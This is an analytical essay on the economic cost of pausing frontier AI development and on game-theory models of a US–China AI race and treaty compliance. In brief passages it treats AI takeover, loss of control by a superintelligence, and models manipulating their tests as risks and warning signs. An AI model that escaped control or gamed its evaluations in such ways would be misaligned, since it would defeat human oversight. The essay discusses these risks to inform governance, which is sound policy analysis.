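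AI is therefore a leading source of American growth in the sense that companies are spending enormous sums on it, but it is not yet a leading source of American income. A president who says the economy depends on AI is right about investment but is predicting that the income will follow.

### Existing models and models not yet built

Under a pause, Anthropic could keep selling Claude, and the businesses that use it could keep using it. A developer that stopped training new models would also save the money it spends on that. The loss of current income should therefore be small at first.

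The loss from a pause would probably grow over time, because part of the recent increase in sales came from better models. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. The figure doesn't show whether they spent more mainly because newer models could do more of their work or because they found new uses for models they already had. A pause would slow sales sharply in the first case, but sales could keep rising for some time in the second. If the United States paused alone, foreign competitors could also catch up and undercut American prices, which a limit shared with other countries would prevent if it worked.

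The second loss is everything that better models would have made possible. Opponents of a slowdown have a strong case here. IFP mentions faster growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, and warns that nobody should take a decision to slow down lightly. If a pause delays a cure by a year, people who would have lived will die, and GDP barely reflects their deaths. In a prospectus that Saini and Wang quote, Anthropic predicts that AI will transform the economy more than industrialization or electricity did. Anthropic has a financial interest in saying this, but many people without one believe something similar.

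How much the United States would lose from a year's delay depends partly on what keeps businesses from using AI more. If the main obstacle is that current models make too many mistakes, a better model would help at once, and delaying it would mean a large loss. If the obstacles are old software, untrained staff and slow approvals, most businesses would adopt the next model at about the same time whether it came out this year or next. In that case, IFP's plan to shift resources into applications would help, because more applications like its example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could offset part of the loss.

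### Investment and share prices built on expected progress

A halt could also do economic damage before anyone felt the lack of new models, because companies have ordered chips and buildings, and investors have bought shares, expecting AI to keep improving.

Anthropic's named contracts for computing power total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu, or almost 14 times its annualized second-quarter revenue of $46 billion. The head of the investment firm Ares Management estimates that firms across the industry plan to spend about $5 trillion on infrastructure between now and 2030, Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. A developer with a fixed set of models might still have enough customers to keep its data centers full, but it would have less reason to order more computing power.

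Investment contributes to growth only when it increases, so if companies kept building data centers at today's record rate, that investment would add nothing to growth. If they cut back, it would reduce growth. Some of the lost spending would have gone to imports, however, which would limit the loss to American production. Suppose a halt cancelled half of the rise in AI-related spending since 2020, or 0.6% of GDP, and half of the cancelled spending would have gone to imported hardware (both halves are invented for illustration). American production would fall by 0.3% of GDP, or about $93 billion a year. Subtracting imports therefore lowers both AI's measured contribution to growth and the estimated loss from a halt. But as Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) explain in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, companies must keep buying hardware to benefit from each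 cheaper and more powerful generation, and weaker investment would delay those gains.

Share prices could fall much faster. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which means investors are paying almost entirely for future growth. If the company turned a quarter of its sales into profit and never grew again, its profits would take about 160 years to add up to its valuation.

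Such expectations can change quickly. On the Friday in November after Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares fell by about 9%, the Nasdaq index by 5.3% and the S&P 500 by 3.7%. The S&P 500 weights its 500 large American companies by market value, so a few very large technology companies can drag down the whole index. Investors were also reacting to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and shares soared the following Monday when Nvidia reinstated him, as Zahn reports in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*. If one executive's departure can help move the market this much, a government ban on building better models could move it far more.

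Falling share prices affect the wider economy because people spend less when they feel poorer. Knightley estimates that household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $500 billion in extra spending over the whole period, or $144 billion a year (0.44% of GDP). This may be too low, because economists usually treat such a rate as annual, which would make the extra spending about $500 billion a year. It may also be too high, because Knightley credits AI with the entire increase in household assets. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that if household wealth did not grow in 2026 after inflation, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June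 and December would be enough to cause that.

Debt adds to the danger. Technology firms have borrowed huge sums for AI over the past year, according to Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*. If a borrower fails, its lenders lose money even if they never expected superintelligence.

Still, there are good reasons not to charge all of this to a halt:

- Some of the workers, materials and credit that go into data centers would go elsewhere. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, an opinion article, reports that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and that some businesses cannot find construction workers.
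- The economy is running hot. Brown reports that prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, and investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December to restrain spending. If AI investment fell, the Fed would have less need to do so.
- Share prices might collapse anyway. The cost of a halt is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and some of the November sellers plainly doubted that AI would pay off even if nobody restricted it.

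Adding the fall in AI companies' market value to the growth lost from models that aren't built would count some of the same income twice, because share prices reflect expected future profits. The additional harm comes from disruption, when builders lose their jobs, borrowers default and frightened households cut their spending. Governments could reduce this disruption by announcing a limit well in advance or tightening it gradually, though a long warning would also give developers time to rush their largest training runs.

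### Advantage over rivals

The third loss is the lead of some months that American companies have over Chinese ones, which they would lose if the United States stopped and China didn't. If both stopped, they would forgo better models, but neither would have to give up its position relative to the other. The lost lead therefore counts against a unilateral halt, and against a treaty only to the extent that China might cheat or catch up under it.

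How much this advantage is worth depends on whether having the most capable model determines which country is more powerful. Amodei believes a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In his September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that China could "militarily dominate democracies" even if it kept control of its AI. The best argument for this view is that some uses of AI can matter without spreading through the economy. A model that can break into an enemy's power grid is useful as soon as it works, and a model that does AI research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

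Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the opposing case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that wide use of a general-purpose technology matters more to a country's long-run power than inventing it first or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries. Later, Japan led in important parts of electronics without overtaking the United States, where businesses used computers more widely. In his account, a large supply of ordinary engineers who could put the technology to work mattered more than a few brilliant inventors.

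Applied to AI, this suggests that the United States would give up much less by pausing. American businesses have barely begun to use existing models intensively, and they could keep expanding that use during a pause. Bauschard reaches a similar conclusion about military power: a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers before it can use a better model to build a fleet of drones. He thinks China could well have AI working in more factories and hospitals while the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

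Ding's argument gives American negotiators one reason to worry. If wide use decides the contest, a freeze on new models would shift competition to factories and robots, where China may be stronger. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, which would make this less of a problem, but negotiators should work out whether a freeze would favor China before anyone signs a treaty.

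Ding's historical cases also unfolded over decades, and machine tools could not design their successors. Soto and colleagues attribute AI's slow spread partly to the high cost of fitting it into each firm's systems. A sufficiently capable model might do that work itself, in which case a country that led at the frontier would also lead in spreading the technology. Ding's view is convincing for ordinary economic growth but less convincing for cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, which are the main reasons people propose a pause.

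### The cost of a one-year halt, worked through

The following example uses invented numbers to show one way to compare the cost of a halt with its benefit. The cost includes only the loss of better models, not a stock market crash or a change in the American lead.

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and new frontier models add 0.5 percentage points to its annual growth. If the government halts frontier development for a year, output would be 0.5%, or $150 billion a year, lower than it would have been. When development resumes, growth returns to its old rate but from a lower starting point, so the economy keeps losing about $150 billion a year until developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

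Now suppose the halt reduces the chance of a disaster that would destroy one year's output, $30 trillion. If the halt lowers output for only one year, it costs $150 billion. It breaks even if it cuts the probability of the disaster by 0.5 percentage points, for instance from 3% to 2.5%, because 0.5% of $30 trillion is $150 billion. If the loss lasts ten years without any recovery, the halt costs $1.5 trillion and must cut the probability by 5 points to break even. These figures ignore discounting, which would make later losses count for less, and economic growth, which would make them larger.

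In general, the required cut in probability is *gN*/*D*, where *g* is the growth lost from a one-year halt in percentage points, *N* is the number of years the loss lasts, and *D* is the cost of the disaster in years of output. The size of the economy cancels out. The growth assumption makes an enormous difference:

| Growth from new frontier models (points a year) | Output lost each year | Break-even cut in probability, one year of loss | Break-even cut, ten years of loss |
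|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $30 billion | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 | $150 billion | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 1 | $300 billion | 1 point | 10 points |
| 3 | $900 billion | 3 points | 30 points |
| 10 | $3 trillion | 10 points | 100 points |

The first column is what new models would add to the economy once people used them, which nobody has yet measured. The 0.73 points that AI investment contributed in early 2026 doesn't belong there because it measures the construction of data centers. Someone who expects AI to add 10 points a year to growth would have to be nearly certain of disaster to accept ten years of losses on these terms. But models that could transform the economy that quickly would probably also be more dangerous, so it makes little sense to raise the growth assumption without also raising the risk.

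The size of the disaster matters just as much. Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $300 billion disaster is only 1% of a year's output. Even if a halt lowered growth by 0.5 points and the loss lasted only one year, it would have to cut the probability of that disaster by 50 percentage points to break even. Cyberattacks on this scale could justify better security and slower releases, but the economic case for a complete halt depends on much worse outcomes.

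To be worth its cost, a halt also has to prevent the disaster rather than postpone it. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of causing a $30 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $3 trillion, and a halt only delays the danger by one year. At a 4% discount rate, the delay is worth about $120 billion, less than the $150 billion the halt costs. The delay is worth much more if researchers use it to make the next models safer. Developers could also recover the lost output quickly after the halt by moving straight to the models they would otherwise have built. That would reduce the cost of the halt, but the sudden jump might bring back some of the danger.

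### Jones on growth and the risk of extinction

The example treats a disaster as lost output. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) what changes when the disaster is human extinction. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a constant yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone. Society uses AI for *T* years and then stops for good. Consumption starts at 1 and reaches *c* = e^(*gT*) if humanity survives, which has probability e^(−*δT*). Society chooses *T* to maximize that probability multiplied by *u*(*c*), the value people get from living at that level of consumption.

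The best time to stop is when *u*(*c*)/(*c* *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them compared with staying alive, so the left side rises until the growth (*g*) no longer justifies the risk (*δ*).

Suppose that AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, so *g*/*δ* is 10, and that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of income is equally valuable, society uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises about 55-fold, and people accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. The two cases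 differ only in how much people value becoming very rich.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones's result as saying that explosive growth justifies the risk of extinction only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. The second condition matters because longer lives and extinction can be compared in the same units. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer can rationally accept more risk than someone who expects only a larger income, and a GDP calculation would not capture that difference.

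Jones's model does not directly assess a one-year pause, because in it a stop is permanent and waiting does not make AI safer. His 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk is more relevant. It uses the roughly $10 million value that American regulators put on preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reports Jones's estimate that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk. In the $30 trillion economy above, that is $300 billion, twice the yearly loss from the halt. The estimate would support a halt only if the halt reduced the risk about as effectively as the spending Jones has in mind.

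Putting the same value on lives changes the worked example drastically. If a disaster killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be about $3,400 trillion, more than a century of output. A halt that cost $150 billion would then break even if it reduced the probability of the disaster by about 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 23,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a more elaborate model and similarly finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of even about 1%, which is at the bottom of the range among AI experts.

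Results like these make almost any precaution look cheap, which is a reason to be careful with them. They depend on a probability nobody can measure and on the assumption that the precaution works. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* objects that this literature assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not consider what incentives it would have. It also describes work in which faster technological progress never raises existential risk and may lower it, because society can reach safer technology sooner. If that is right, a halt could cost $150 billion a year and increase existential risk.

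## Working out when restraint pays better than racing

The break-even sums for a one-year halt cover only the United States' decision and its cost to the United States. But the result also depends on what China does, and neither government controls the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help work out when both countries would gain by holding back and when each could rely on the other to do it. Much of the dispute about AI treaties is about which of two simple games better describes the two governments' situation.

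### The same choices in two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races no matter what the other does, but in a stag hunt, each side does best by holding back if it is sure the other will too. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A hunter who doubts his partner hunts rabbits instead, which he can catch alone.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, explains that a race to build superintelligence can be either game, depending on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gets 10 for winning with a controllable AI and −10 for losing to its rival, and that both countries get −90 if the winner loses control. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

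With a 2% chance that the winner loses control, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −11.6, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, −11.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If the United States races alone, it gets 98% of 10 minus 2% of 90, which is 8, compared with 0 if both countries hold back. If China races, the United States gets −1.8 by racing and −11.6 by holding back. The United States therefore races in both cases, and so does China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country ends up with −1.8 when both could have had 0.

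Now let the chance of losing control be 20%:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

The United States now loses 10 if it races against a restrained China, so it would rather hold back. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, because it would suffer a catastrophe either way and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, which makes this a stag hunt.

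The game changes at the point where racing alone has an expected value of zero. This happens when *q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *q* is the chance of losing control, *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the catastrophe. In this example, the threshold is 10%. It would be 1% if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two were equally large.

The post concludes that in a stag hunt a treaty strictly needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is assuring each side of what the other is doing. The lower the chance of losing control, the more assurance a country needs. With the payoffs above, it should hold back only if its confidence that the other will do the same is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). At a 50% chance of losing control, 11% confidence is enough. At 20%, the country needs 44% confidence. At 11%, where it is only just worried enough to prefer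 mutual restraint, it needs 90%.

This also helps with an objection from Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI treaties whom the post quotes. Ash argues that nobody launches a nuclear attack because the target can fire back, whereas a country that has stopped building AI can't retaliate if its rival secretly finishes first. The post correctly replies that how bad losing is doesn't change which game the countries are in, but it does change how much confidence they need. If the harm from losing is 30 instead of 10, the confidence needed at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 62%. Ash's objection is a good argument for demanding strong verification, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

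The same logic applies even if neither country stops completely. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a probability *x*, less than one half, of arriving first. Arriving first is worth *A*, arriving second is worth *B*, and haste harms both countries by an amount *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and otherwise it has the structure of a stag hunt.

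Say that first place is worth 100, second place 40, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Winning is worth 60 more than coming second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 12. Mutual restraint is stable if the shared harm from accelerating is above 12, even though the prize is worth 100. The danger of AI should therefore be compared with the small part of its benefits that a country would gain through haste, but politicians tend to compare it with everything AI might bring. A country that can quickly adopt what its rival invents gains even less from haste, because second place is then worth more.

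### Racing to the precipice

The two-choice games don't show how dangerous a race becomes once it starts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this danger, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, with a payoff of 0 for everyone.

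A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much ability matters relative to cutting corners, so a team gains a lot by cutting corners when *μ* is low.

Each team cuts safety because taking slightly fewer precautions improves its chance of winning. Its rivals do the same, and all of them keep cutting until the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning. They might all be better off if they agreed to keep their precautions, but in the basic model they have no way to make such an agreement.

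The surprising result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| *μ* and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
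| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins, so it mostly sees the added danger. With full information and maximum enmity, the weaker team would drop every precaution rather than lose, so the stronger team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.3, it wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is low and cutting safety matters a lot, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own, though complete ignorance is still the safest.

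Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and no information, that chance is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

American and Chinese developers publish test scores and study each other's models, so their race looks more like the last column than the first. In this model, the harm comes from knowing how strong a rival is, so treaty inspections could make things worse if they revealed more about that. A stag hunt requires knowing whether the rival is keeping to the rules. An inspection system should therefore report whether a data center complied and reveal as little as possible about how good its models are.

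Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, return to a choice between racing and pausing, but they let one country start ahead and let a catastrophe cost more than winning is worth. Their preprint has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable countries that expect the winner to take everything and have little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give three ranges:

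- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other races.

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both countries race or both pause. It then accepts a mutual pause once the harm from a catastrophe is about 0.4 times the value of a safe win, but the follower keeps racing until the harm is about 2.8 times that value. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the leader's temptation to race peaks when the two are evenly matched, while the follower's keeps growing as the gap widens, because a country that expects to lose anyway risks less by gambling. Their statement that the temptation peaks when rivals are neck and neck is therefore true only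 of the leader. If China is behind, it may be harder to persuade than the United States, even if it fears a loss of control just as much.

The threshold also depends on how much advantage winning brings. If winning brings only 70% of the assumed advantage, the threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Ding argues that wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it first. If that is correct, winning the race would bring less advantage, which would make restraint easier.

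### Bargaining over terms that will last

A government that prefers some agreement to none still has to settle on a particular one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation between states into two linked phases. States first bargain over the terms and then have to keep them. He models the second phase as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Earlier theorists emphasized that repeated dealings help states cooperate. A state that cheats loses the later benefits of cooperation, so the longer it expects the relationship to last, the more it has to lose. The political scientist James Fearon accepts this but points out that expecting a long relationship also makes each side bargain harder, because it will live with the terms for longer. Both sides may hold out for a better deal and delay the agreement.

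Suppose one clause, perhaps on which older chips count toward a limit, is worth $5 billion a year to China. China would be unlikely to delay a one-year pause to win it. In a twenty-year treaty, the clause would be worth $100 billion before discounting, and China might accept a year of stalemate to get it. The United States would have the same reason to resist. Meanwhile, both countries would keep building more capable models, which is especially harmful when capability is advancing as fast as it is now.

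This creates a problem for treaties like the MIRI draft, which might stay in force for decades. ASlong duration would make the treaty more worth keeping, but it also gives China more reason to fight over a freeze that would leave it second. A short agreement with a fixed end is easier to sign but harder to keep. Each party would cheat in the last period because it would have no future cooperation left to lose. Both know this in the period before, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Abraham and colleagues note that cooperation can survive if the parties don't know when the game will end and care enough about the future. A short agreement that the parties expect to renew might have some of the advantages of both, although each renewal would reopen the bargaining.

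### The condition for keeping an agreement

Once the terms are set, each party must weigh keeping them against attempting a breakout, which means abandoning the limits, secretly or openly, to gain a decisive advantage. Let *C* be the value to a party of continued mutual restraint, *T* the value of a successful breakout, and *P* the value of being caught. Let *d* be the chance that the other party detects the breakout in time to stop it from succeeding.

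A party that cheats gets *T* with probability 1 − *d* and *P* with probability *d*. It therefore complies when

*C* ≥ (1 − *d*)*T* + *dP*.

If *T* is larger than *P*, this is the same as *d* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *P*). With *C* = 60, *T* = 100 and *P* = 20, the party stands to gain 40 by cheating successfully, and the difference between succeeding and being caught is 80. The chance of detection must be at least 40/80, or one half. The table varies these invented numbers:

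| Situation | *C* | *T* | *P* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 100 | 20 | 1/2 |
| Larger prize | 60 | 140 | 20 | 2/3 |
| Breakout is more dangerous to the party itself | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1/3 |
| Party keeps more of its gains when caught | 60 | 100 | 40 | 2/3 |
| Restraint costs more, prize is larger, party keeps more | 50 | 120 | 40 | 7/8 |

An agreement that satisfies this condition for every party is self-enforcing. Each party prefers to keep it because of what the others would do if it cheated, so no world government has to compel anyone. If *T* is lower than *C*, the party would not cheat even if nobody were watching, as in the stag hunt. If *P* is higher than *C*, no inspection system can help, because the party would rather be caught than comply and could leave the agreement.

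How much a party values a breakout depends on how dangerous it believes the breakout would be. Suppose a breakout is worth 120 if the AI stays under control and −80 if it doesn't. A party that sees a 10% chance of losing control values the breakout at 100 and complies if the chance of detection is at least one half. At a 20% chance of losing control, the value falls to 80 and the required chance of detection to one third. At 30%, the breakout is worth 60, no more than restraint, so the party complies even without inspection.

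Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes designing an agreement around this kind of calculation. She is a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, so negotiators should make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance is the rational choice. In the notation above, this means raising *d* and lowering *P*. Washington and Beijing each need assurance that they could catch a secret project in the other's country. How often inspectors could detect cheating is a separate and largely technical question.

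Frontier AI is hard to limit partly because it is worth so much commercially. Missiles earn no revenue, so two countries that stop building them save money, whereas countries that hold back on AI give up sales and useful inventions. AI's commercial value therefore makes restraint less attractive, and it also increases the gain from a breakout. It weakens the punishment too, since a company caught breaking the limit may still have its chips, its new model and what its engineers learned. The last row of the table combines these three effects, which raise the required chance of detection from one half to seven eighths.

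Income earned before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives also affects whether restraint is stable. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries develop AI over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. If that chance is 10%, an average of nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. In the earlier example, haste gained a country 12, and restraint was stable if the shared cost exceeded 12. If racing also earns a country 1 more per round than restraint does, the extra income averages 9 in total, and the shared cost must exceed 21 for restraint to be stable.

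The usual threat in repeated games, that both sides will go back to racing for good if one cheats, is also weaker for AI. In a missile race, this threat punishes both countries because they must pay for weapons they would rather not need. A resumed AI race might bring in more money than restraint for as long as it lasts. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the threat can deter cheating only if mutual restraint leaves countries better off in the meantime than mutual racing. It probably would for a purely military project, but it might not for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so a treaty would need some penalty beyond a return to racing.

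Negotiators can make restraint more attractive by letting people keep using existing models and developers keep building new applications for them. A narrow limit on AI systems that improve themselves costs less income than a freeze on all new models, so for the same prize from winning the race, restraint can pay off with a lower chance of detecting violations. But violations of narrow limits are often the hardest to detect.

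### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating even on the premises of its advocates, many of whom believe the prize is too large for restraint to work. Those premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

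If that is true, China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centers before the project finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Or it might steal the work, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. If the spying succeeded, the United States would lose its lead, and if it failed, China would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this dilemma only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the United States could hide the project, or if China thought it could win the race. The first contradicts the reason for racing, they consider the second unlikely, and the third means a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

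The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves so fast that nobody else can keep up, which is when its developers would find it hardest to control. A system that could defeat the Chinese military could presumably also defeat the American one. The third danger is that, if the project succeeds, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would endanger the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

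Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that the other will, which is why they say verification could be "far from perfect". The threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint at 10. If they valued it at 3, the threshold would be 50%.

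The argument is a very good reply to people who want a crash program to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion from slightly different dangers: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control. They add that nobody can count AI capability the way one counts aircraft, so two countries might go to war with each believing it was stronger. Cold War negotiators had this problem to a lesser degree.

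The argument is less convincing when applied to today's industry. Katzke and Futerman believe that inspectors could monitor a superintelligence project because it would look different from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the country under inspection. Katzke and Futerman concede that this balance is probably too difficult to strike for AI in general. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell ordinary AI and use the same chips and many of the same staff for both, so inspectors looking for a superintelligence project would have to examine the commercial work too.

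They also say that the United States can preserve a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. This was easier to believe before AI systems did so much of the work of developing their successors. A government that wants American companies to keep selling the best models may therefore end up racing to superintelligence without deciding to.

Their premise about military advantage is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a newer essay in which Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, countries have less to gain militarily from racing and less reason to launch a preventive attack. That would make restraint easier, mostly because of the smaller gain, but the commercial reasons to keep building would remain.

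### Governments that see different games

The payoff tables assume both governments have the same fears, but real governments may not. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Suppose that in the first example the United States believes the chance of losing control is 5%, while China believes it is 20%. The United States then prefers to race even if China holds back, because racing alone is worth 5. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it expects the United States to race. Mutual restraint therefore depends on whether the less worried government is worried enough.

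Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert letters, opinion polls, the international declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is reasonable evidence about scientists and voters, but weaker about the governments that would have to sign a treaty. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues write only that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

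People within each country also have their own incentives. Roussel and colleagues mention the "nested games" inside each country, such as the American election every four years. A president may care much more about what happens before the next election than about later decades. Suppose the 60 points that restraint is worth in the compliance example arrive evenly over ten years, and a president counts only the first four. Restraint is then worth 24 points to him. If the results of a breakout would come at once, the chance of detection has to rise from one half to 95% to keep him in the agreement. Company executives have their own incentives too, and a commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging might accept a risk that his country would not.

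A harder problem for the stag hunt is the belief that winning is the safe outcome. Katzke and Futerman give an example against their own conclusion. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as the catastrophe. It therefore builds. To change that decision, verification would have to bring the American estimate of a secret Chinese success below 10%. If American officials trusted their own engineers enough to put the risk of building at 1%, inspectors would have to rule out a Chinese project almost completely.

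Some scholars argue that moving faster could be safer. Sarah Kreps, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers produced with RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If they come from the ambiguous period, a pause would prolong them. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

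To address disagreement about the risk, Wagman, like IFP, proposes a limit that takes effect only when triggered. Her warning signs include not only automated research but also attempts by models to manipulate their tests and sudden jumps in chip use. Specified work would slow or stop when those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a reason to doubt that restraint would hold when it was needed. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, he argues that if both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, both will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake. In the compliance example, doubling the perceived risk of losing control from 10% to 20% lowered the required chance of detection from one half to one third. But suppose the same evidence also leads a government to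 value a controllable AI at 200 instead of 120. The breakout is then worth 144, and the required chance of detection rises to 68%. Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier only if it grows faster than the apparent value of winning.

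## Calculating how long the American lead would last

A country that slows its own AI companies uses up some of its lead. The length of the American lead would determine how long the United States could pause alone before China caught up or, if both countries paused, how much time each had to respond when the other cheated. The first questions to answer are Bauschard's: on which capabilities does the United States lead, by how much, and for how long?

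### Measuring the gap

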